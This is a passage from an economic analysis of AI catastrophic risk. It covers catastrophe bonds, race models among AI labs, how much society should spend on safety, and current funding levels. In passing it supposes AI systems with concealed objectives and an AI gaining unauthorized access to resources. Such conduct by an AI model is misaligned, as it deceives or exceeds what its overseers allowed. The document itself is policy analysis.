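The proposal assumes investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10 to 14 percent because the risk is so uncertain. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the fund would hold $350 million to $500 million. It might eventually grow to $5 billion, which is 0.005 percent of a $100 trillion loss.

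The coupon could still influence research, because AI Frontiers would tie it to an independent index of each lab's safety practices. If better practices reduced a lab's coupon from 14 to 10 percent on $1 billion of coverage, the lab would save $40 million a year. That would more than pay for the earlier $10 million project to detect concealed objectives, but only if the people who compiled the index gave the lab credit for the work.

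The contract also has to define a catastrophe. Waiting for a court decision would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not correspond to actual harm. An AI catastrophe would probably also cause AI stocks to crash, so investors could lose money on the bonds and their stocks at once. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would at least suggest that investors consider the risk higher than developers do.

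### Three labs in a race

None of these remedies makes a lab pay for the pressure it puts on its competitors. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese labs catch up, OpenAI responds by moving faster and less carefully, and one of OpenAI's systems causes harm. A court would probably not hold Meta responsible.

Gan models a race between labs to estimate how much this kind of pressure matters. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research, while the share for safety research is fixed at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. If there is no catastrophe, the lab that wins commercial leadership gets half of the industry's value. A one-year head start on a competitor multiplies a lab's odds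 of beating it by 2.5.

The three labs finish in 18 months when they race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. They would take 69 months under a common rule that set the best speed for the three together, and the chance would be 5.8 percent. That speed is based only on what the labs themselves would lose, so society might want them to go slower still.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. The unit is cumulative hazard, in which 1 percent is roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe when the danger is small. Three forces determine the answer:

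- **Discounting.** Money is worth less if it arrives later. At Gan's discount rate, a month's delay has to reduce the hazard by 0.25 percent to be worthwhile for the industry as a whole.
- **The hazard externality.** When one lab slows down, it reduces only its own third of the hazard but bears the full cost of its delay. The requirement therefore triples to 0.75 percent.
- **The contest.** The lab also becomes less likely to win. This adds another 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent.

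The following table shows what the labs do when Gan removes some of these forces.

| Forces that remain | Reduction required per month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Discounting and the contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Discounting and the hazard externality | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting only, as under the common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

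The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much safety in return for any sacrifice, including a lower chance of winning. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 percent when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when it comes second.

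These labs would already lose everything they have in a catastrophe, so they bear as much of the loss as they can, and they race anyway. Making them liable for everyone else's losses would change little, because they would have nothing left to pay with. Fining them for speed or charging them for near misses could still slow them down, because they would have to pay while they were solvent.

The numbers are assumptions about a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then makes the contest just strong enough to produce that result. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any racing that the other two forces can't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is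 below about 12 percent, no contest of this kind produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those figures don't assume development at full speed.

Gan's results on safety research are less encouraging than the abundance argument suggests. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept to their original speed, but they respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66 percent. Requiring every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety lowers the chance to 54 percent if the labs race, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule on speed.

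One lab can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it adopts the speed of the common rule, its competitors reduce the share of their computing power that they use for capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. The labs would slow to the common rule's speed without any agreement if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs would probably delay publication or keep some findings secret, and foreign competitors could use whatever they published.

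### When selfish firms slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic. They model two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety, which includes both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed pace that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

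Suppose that a firm at top speed increases its own profit by 12 percent a year and reduces its competitor's by 8 percent. Safety advances at half the top speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 2 percent, without any risk. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three possibilities:

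- If racing carries a risk below 2 percent a year, both firms race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the lost safety.
- If the risk is between 2 and 6 percent, both would prefer to keep pace with safety. They can do so if each threatens to race when the other breaks away, but they may also race because each expects the other to.
- If the risk is above 6 percent, permanent racing isn't stable. Slowing to the pace of safety costs a firm 6 percent a year in growth, so a leading firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its competitor never did.

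Frontier developers that care only about themselves still have a reason to prevent a catastrophe, because they would lose everything they own, even though that may be only 1 percent of the total loss.

The danger in Gan's baseline is far above 6 percent a year, yet the labs still race. One reason is that they choose a speed at the start and stick to it, so they can't reward a competitor for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do both. Real labs can also change speed, but the threat of punishment works only if they can see what their competitors are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes cooperation harder, because a firm can build up a lead before anyone responds. Outside evaluators who work inside the labs could help by reporting such progress early. Cooperation also gets harder if safety has already fallen far behind, because the leader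 would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

Faster alignment research also makes firms more willing to slow down. If safety in the example advanced at three quarters of the top speed, firms would lose less growth by keeping pace with it, so the risk thresholds at which they slow down would fall from 2 and 6 percent to 1 and 3 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research makes racing less dangerous, so labs do more of it. Cheap automated alignment research would probably have both effects, and neither model can establish which would be stronger.

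Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about very large risks. In the paper's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the winner takes nearly everything. If the AGI is misaligned, both players suffer equally no matter who deployed it. This harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting the other do so, so even making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't make either player wait.

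Tan shows that liability equal to twice each player's own loss would solve the problem. But a lab that couldn't pay for the catastrophe couldn't pay double its cost. Sharing the prize, so that the loser also benefits, could work without bankrupting anyone. Tan also doubts that smaller disasters would slow the race, because they wouldn't change what the winner gets.

The disagreement is mainly about whether a lab that slows down makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop together and stay stopped, while in Tan's, each player assumes that if it waits, the other will go ahead. At least one chief executive, Elon Musk, has reasoned like Tan's players. Friedman quotes him as saying of humanoid robots and superintelligence that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

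### How the number of labs matters

If each lab expects the others to continue, more labs should make the problem worse. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which firms choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. That choice makes the model more relevant to spending on alignment research than Gan's or Fudenberg and Koh's. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda said in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took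 part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they use enough of the extra resources for safety that the risk falls, but when there are many, the risk rises. Whether a subsidy or a fall in research costs makes AGI safer could therefore depend on the number of firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what every lab keeps. Otherwise they speed up, because the cautious lab has made it easier for them to win.

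Competition can also make firms deploy too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay deployment to learn from its competitors' experience without taking the risk itself. If every firm waits for another to go first, they may deploy later than would be best for them as a group. A premature race is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

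## How much society should pay to reduce the risk, and how much is spent

A lab will pay no more to avoid a catastrophe than it would itself lose. Society would lose far more, mostly in people's lives. Economists have a standard way of pricing small changes in the risk of death, and some have applied it to AI.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It isn't the price of a particular person's life, since few people would accept $10 million in return for certain death.

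Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from what people spend on smoke alarms or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

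*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this method to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, about $85,000, but the money would protect 40 or more years of life, and people could spread the cost. Over 20 years, they would pay $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP. This is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay at most half as much to remove half of it.

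Jones compares spending to reduce AI risk with the response to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones accepts that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

The $10 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000. A 1 percent risk is 100 times larger, and a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one. Jones's full model allows for this by assuming that each further dollar is harder to give up.

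### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person spends a share *x* of each year's income on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. After *T* years, a one-time catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*(*x*))·*β*·*V*.

Here *u* is the person's satisfaction from consumption, *p*(*x*) is the risk that remains, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* makes the future count slightly less than the present. The remaining risk can be written as

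*p*(*x*) = *h*·[(1 − *m*) + *m*·(1 − *q*)^(*Tx*)],

where *h* is the initial risk, *m* is the fraction of it that money can remove at all, and *q* is the fraction of that removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline sets *h* at 1 percent, *m* and *q* at one half, and *T* at ten years. Spending an entire year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

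The person should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption is worth as much as the safety it buys. Jones shows that this condition implies

*x*/(1 − *x*) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 percent more. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. People should then spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

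Solving the full model gives larger numbers:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
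| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending falls below the baseline when money is less effective, because it isn't worth spending as much, and also when money is more effective, because a smaller amount achieves most of the benefit.

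The best amount is sometimes zero. Jones's rule of thumb is to multiply *q*, *T* and the value of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, and to spend nothing if the result is below 1. In the baseline, the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall to 0.6 if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

Since nobody knows the right parameter values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When Jones allowed initial risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of simulations in which optimal spending was zero fell to 13 percent.

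### A problem with the large numbers

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of time periods. The model counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted the lost consumption in all ten years, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. At an initial risk of 5 percent, society should spend about 8 percent of GDP, and at 10 percent, the original 15.8 percent. The same correction reduces the simpler formula's result from 1.8 percent to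 about 0.2 percent.

These figures are from a March 2025 draft. Jones still gave an average of about 8 percent in a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, and suggested spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

Very large spending can therefore still make sense, but only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed. The 5 to 10 percent risk that AI researchers give in surveys would be high enough if the danger came within ten years, but not all the surveys include such a deadline. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, also doubts the estimates, because people are bad at judging such probabilities and the wording of the questions may have influenced their answers.

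In other models, too, people would pay a great deal to remove the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 70 percent of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction. Like the $100,000 a person, this is the value of removing the risk, whether or not anyone knows how to do it.

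### Starting from programs that governments could fund

Shulman and Thornley begin with things the US government could buy. Their package includes vaccines, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, and would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They calculate its value as follows:

1. They assume the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in those ten years by 0.1 percentage points. A global catastrophe is one that kills at least 5 billion people.
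2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of that, or about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit might not arrive until the end of the ten years. Discounting it at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

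The package is therefore worth more than it costs, even with cautious numbers at every step and only Americans counted. Shulman and Thornley expect the risk to fall by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems reasonable, but it is impossible to check.

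The calculation also doesn't show that the AI spending is worthwhile on its own. Pandemic programs take most of the money, while AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion over the decade. Using the same cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. In Jones's baseline, it would lower the risk by only about 0.0001 percentage points, because Jones assumes that even spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If a good research program could achieve more than that baseline implies, the case for a modest budget is much stronger than in Jones's model.

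Governments can free ride too. Shulman and Thornley describe a program that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it is too expensive for the United States to fund alone, but a group of countries could gain by splitting the cost. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a US government that counted only American lives would ignore most of the people the program protected.

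### Asking people directly

Both calculations assume that people value protection from an AI catastrophe much as they value protection from an accident at work. Researchers could test this by asking people how much they would pay, but the closest surveys don't include that question.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that they preferred safety to innovation. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale, for example, how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though this does not show that they would pay for one.

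There is some reason to expect low answers if a survey asks people what they would pay to reduce the risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested different messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about existential risk did the least to mobilize them. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each person, or $1,000 a year for ten years. Many voters would probably reject a tax that high. They might value the reduction at less than $10,000, or they might doubt that the tax would reduce the risk. A useful survey would have to distinguish between these two reasons.

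### What philanthropists spend

The most complete public list of donors is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026 from grant databases, announcements and guesses. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $550 million, and its forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. Both totals may count some money twice, because several of the funders give to one another.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to the bulletin, two of Coefficient Giving's funds made $400 million in public grants in 2025. This total excludes private grants, and it may include money for other dangers, because one of the funds covers global catastrophic risks in general. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion.

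The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026. By mid-2026 it had announced $130 million in grants. Its "AI resilience" program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so alignment research may get only a small part of the money.

"AI safety" can cover more than alignment research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $34 million in 2025, 86 percent of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The author sorted 89 organizations based on their websites. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and certification of data centers, which are attempts to restrict AI rather than research on aligning it.

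Recipients' announcements can't simply be added to these totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments that the research group received in 2025. The money comes from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, so much of it may already be in the funders' figures. FAR.AI may also spend it over several years.

Spending on AI safety could grow much larger. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic went public in November. The projection covers all causes. If 5% of the money went to AI safety, it would add $2 billion a year.

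### What governments and developers spend

Governments spend little on alignment research specifically. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) puts at £15 million. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Canada has joined it with $1 million for four research projects. Each project gets at most $165,000 a year, which would cover a small university team. In the United States, Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the National Science Foundation in 2023.

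Broader definitions give much larger spending figures. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) describes a British plan from October 2026 that includes £70 million for a center on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national cyber shield. These programs could limit the damage from misused AI, but they don't make AI systems pursue their developers' aims. OpenAI and Anthropic have also together pledged up to £200 million for a British biosecurity lab, though some of this may not be cash.

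Developers probably spend more than anyone else on alignment research, but no frontier developer seems to publish the dollar amount. The best clue is Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of July. If a lab spent $10 billion a year on research compute, that share would put $600 million into safety, not counting salaries, which is more than all the donors in the bulletin gave in 2025.

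| Source | Amount | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed philanthropists, 2025 | About $550 million | Research, policy, training and some related risks | Mostly granted, partly estimated |
| Listed philanthropists, 2026 | About $1.8 billion | The same, with more biosecurity and cybersecurity | Projected |
| UK Alignment Project | £15 million | Alignment research | Committed |
| Canada's contribution | $1 million | Alignment research | Committed |
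| US National Science Foundation, 2023 | $20 million | AI safety research | Awarded or announced |
| UK security programs, 2026 | £415 million | Cyber defense and other protection | Allocated |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, for a UK lab | Up to £200 million | Biosecurity | Pledged |
| Developers' own research | Unknown | Alignment research, evaluation and safeguards | Spent |

Older figures are much smaller. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of $9 million for 2017. People still often quote about $100 million for 2024. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) used that figure to argue that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The post doesn't explain what the $100 million includes, and the donors in the bulletin gave over five times that much a year later.

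### The ratio under different definitions

The size of the gap depends on what counts as safety spending and on how much people think society should spend. The table below compares three spending totals with Jones's minimum of $310 billion a year and with the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. The broad total adds the British programs and the labs' biosecurity pledge to the expected donations. It converts pounds at $1.33 and assumes that all the money is spent in one year.

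| Definition | Yearly spending | Jones's minimum is larger by a factor of | Shulman and Thornley's AI budget is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: philanthropy in 2025 | $0.55 billion | 560 | 1.8 |
| Philanthropy expected in 2026 | $1.8 billion | 170 | 0.6 |
| Broad: also British programs and the labs' pledge | $2.6 billion | 120 | 0.4 |

If frontier developers spent another $5 billion a year on their own safety research, Jones's minimum would be about 40 times the broad total. Even the narrow total includes more than alignment research, because the bulletin doesn't separate research from policy work. Counting only outside funding for alignment research would make the ratios larger.

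Whether society spends enough depends far more on the choice of benchmark than on the definition of spending. Society spends less than 1 percent of what it should by Jones's benchmark, but donors alone may have spent more than enough in 2026 by Shulman and Thornley's. Shulman and Thornley estimated the cost of a set of projects. Jones asked how much would be worth spending if money kept reducing the risk at an assumed rate, even after society had paid for every project anyone has thought of.

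### What another dollar would buy

A high willingness to pay justifies spending money only if the money reduces the risk. Suppose Sally would pay $100,000 for a cure for her illness, but no doctor has one. She should spend nothing on treatment, and the $100,000 gap doesn't mean she is neglecting her health. She might still want to fund research into a cure, but she needs some idea of its chance of success.

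Lashkari argues that it is unclear what the spending in Jones's paper would buy, and that many proposals for reducing the risk would also change how fast companies develop AI. If the safest step is to delay a model by six months, the main loss is six months without the model, which wouldn't appear in anyone's safety budget. A country could then be careful and spend little. Lashkari also notes that all investment in AI came to about 1 percent of US GDP at the time, so Jones's minimum would have matched it.

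Grantmakers have had trouble spending far smaller sums. Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding. When the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised to find few excellent projects ready to start. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Coefficient Giving's 226 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. At that size, $310 billion would pay for about 175,000 grants a year.

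This evidence shows that spending can't rise a hundredfold next year, but not that more money would be useless. Good projects are scarce partly because there has been little funding, and few people train for jobs that don't exist. Hazell notes that grantmakers also recruit founders and help design new organizations, so they can create some of the projects they fund. A government that promised $5 billion a year for ten years would probably get more good proposals than one that offered the full $50 billion at once.

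A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post points out that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, 2,000 times cheaper than $10 million. At that price, $10 billion would save 2 million people. To save as many on average, $10 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.024 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. That threshold is much higher than 1 in 65,000, though the charities couldn't absorb unlimited money at the same price. Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones was using the standards US policymakers already apply to American lives. By those standards, a program can be worth funding without being the best use of the money.

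Spending is an even worse measure of neglect when prices are falling. If AI agents cut the cost of a lab's safety research from $10 million to $2 million, the lab could spend 80% less and learn just as much, yet its budget would fall further short of a fixed spending target.

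## What a fall in the cost of research does to the gap: a worked model

When safety research gets cheaper, a lab should do more of it, but society should want more too. The three-lab example, with two changes, can show when the gap between what the lab does and what society wants closes. The price of research now falls, and there is only one lab, which removes free riding among labs. That lab bears 1 percent of the loss, about the most that a company worth $1 trillion could bear.

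### When each unit removes the same fraction of the risk

As before, the initial risk *h* is 10 percent, a catastrophe costs *L* = $100 trillion, and *S* units of safety knowledge, at a price of *c* each, reduce the risk to *h*·e^(−*S*). The lab counts a fraction φ of the loss, here 1 percent, and society counts all of it. Each should stop when a little more knowledge is worth exactly what it costs:

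- Lab: *S* = ln(φ·*L*·*h*/*c*)
- Society: *S* = ln(*L*·*h*/*c*)

The difference is ln(1/φ), or 4.6 units, at any price. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 units, so 4.6 units would take about four and a half years at that pace.

Putting these amounts back into the risk formula gives a remaining risk of *c*/(φ·*L*) for the lab and *c*/*L* for society. The lab leaves a risk equal to the price of one unit divided by the lab's own potential loss, which is $1 trillion here.

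| Price per unit | Units the lab buys | Units best for society | Lab's spending | Risk the lab leaves | Risk best for society | Cost of leaving it to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.3 | 6.9 | $23.0 billion | 1% | 0.01% | $944 billion |
| $1 billion | 4.6 | 9.2 | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | 0.001% | $94 billion |
| $100 million | 6.9 | 11.5 | $0.7 billion | 0.01% | 0.0001% | $9.4 billion |

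The last column shows how much worse off society is because the lab decides. The lab leaves an expected loss of *c*/φ, while society would leave only *c*. The lab also saves *c*·ln(1/φ) by doing less research. The cost to society is therefore

*c*·(1/φ − 1 − ln(1/φ)),

which comes to 94.4 times the price of a unit when φ is 1 percent.

A hundredfold fall in the price of research makes the remaining risk and the cost to society 100 times smaller. At $100 million a unit, the lab voluntarily reaches the 0.01 percent risk that would have been best for society at $10 billion. But at the new price the best level for society is 0.0001 percent, so the lab's risk is still 100 times too high.

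A subsidy, unlike a fall in cost, can close the gap between the amount of research the lab buys and the amount that is best for society. Suppose research still costs $10 billion a unit and the government pays 99 percent of it. The lab then pays $100 million a unit and buys 6.9 units, as it would if the cost had fallen to $100 million. But each unit still uses $10 billion of people's time and computing power, and at that cost 6.9 units is also the best amount for society.

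Both risk curves in this section resemble ones that economists use for computer security. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2002 model in which a company pays to make a security breach less likely. In the original model, the company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its expected loss. The lab's own expected loss is $100 billion, so it would never spend more than $36.8 billion on research, even though the expected loss to everyone is $10 trillion. It would spend the full $36.8 billion if a unit of research cost that much. At lower prices it spends less, so its safety budget can fall while risk also falls.

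### When research gets harder as it goes on

Now suppose the remaining risk is *h*/*S*, and count the knowledge that already exists as one unit, so the risk starts at 10 percent. One more unit halves the risk. The next halving takes two units, and the one after that takes four.

The best amount of knowledge is now √(φ·*L*·*h*/*c*) units for the lab and √(*L*·*h*/*c*) units for society. The lab therefore has √φ, or 10 percent, of society's best amount, whatever the price of research.

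When a unit of knowledge costs $10 billion, the lab has 3.2 units and leaves a risk of 3.2 percent, while society would want 31.6 units and a risk of 0.32 percent. At $100 million a unit, the lab has 31.6 units and society would want 316. The lab's risk falls only tenfold, to 0.32 percent. The cost of leaving the decision to the lab also falls tenfold, from $2.6 trillion to $256 billion, but the gap in knowledge grows from 28 units to 285.

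Tsoy's model of everyday errors has a more general curve, in which the cost of errors falls with the amount of training raised to a power *β*. If catastrophic risk followed that curve, the lab would have a fraction φ^(1/(1+*β*)) of the knowledge best for society. This is 5 percent if *β* is one half, 10 percent if it is 1, and 32 percent if it is 3. But a higher *β* also means that the same proportional shortfall in knowledge leaves more excess risk. The lab leaves about 5 times the socially best level of risk if *β* is one half, and 32 times if it is 3. How close a lab comes to the ideal amount of research is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is.

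Cheaper computing power or AI agents might also do little to lower the cost of producing knowledge. In Gan's model of how labs divide their computing power, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing, and the rest grows with the square root of safety research's share. To learn twice as fast, a lab would have to raise that share ninefold, from 5 to 45 percent. Gan assumes that learning depends only on the share, so a lab that doubled its total computing power would learn no faster. That seems too pessimistic for the kind of research that agents did in Anthropic's experiments, where more computing meant more attempts.

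### When the lab would otherwise do nothing

The formulas apply only if the lab does some research. If φ·*L*·*h* is below *c*, even the first bit of knowledge is worth less to the lab than it costs, so the lab does none.

A smaller lab with $50 billion at stake, or 0.05 percent of the total loss, has an expected loss of $5 billion without research. At $10 billion a unit it buys no research, and the risk stays at 10 percent. If the price halves to $5 billion, the lab still buys none, but society would want 7.6 units instead of 6.9, so the gap grows. At $1 billion a unit the lab buys 1.6 units, which cuts the risk to 2 percent, and at $100 million it buys 3.9 units, which cuts it to 0.2 percent.

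Labs with little to lose could therefore ignore a fall in price for some time and then respond strongly. This matters most for precautions that every lab must take.

### When checking doesn't get cheaper

Suppose people have to check each unit of research before anyone can rely on it, and this costs another $1 billion that automation doesn't reduce. The lab then leaves a risk of (*c* + $1 billion)/(φ·*L*):

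| Price of research | Price including checking | Risk the lab leaves |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $11 billion | 1.1% |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | 0.2% |
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 0.11% |
| Free | $1 billion | 0.1% |

In the model, the cost of research has fallen 100-fold, to $100 million a unit, but the cost of checked research has fallen only 10-fold. Even if research were free, a risk of 0.1 percent would remain, and society would be $94 billion worse off than under its best choice.

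*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect costs to diverge like this. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for mistakes to show and divided by the expert's experience. More computing power doesn't directly reduce that cost.

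They also warn that experts' wages could rise faster than their productivity as they gain experience. If the cost of checking rose from $1 billion to $3 billion, the lab would leave a risk of at least 0.3 percent even if research were free, compared with 0.2 percent when research and checking cost $1 billion each.

### When the lab does everything society would want

The gap can close completely if the amount of useful research is limited. Suppose each unit still removes 63 percent of the remaining risk, but nobody can find more than six units. Doing all six is best for society if a unit costs less than $24.8 billion, and best for the lab if it costs less than $248 million. At $100 million a unit, the lab therefore does all six, which is also the most society could do, and the remaining risk is 0.025 percent.

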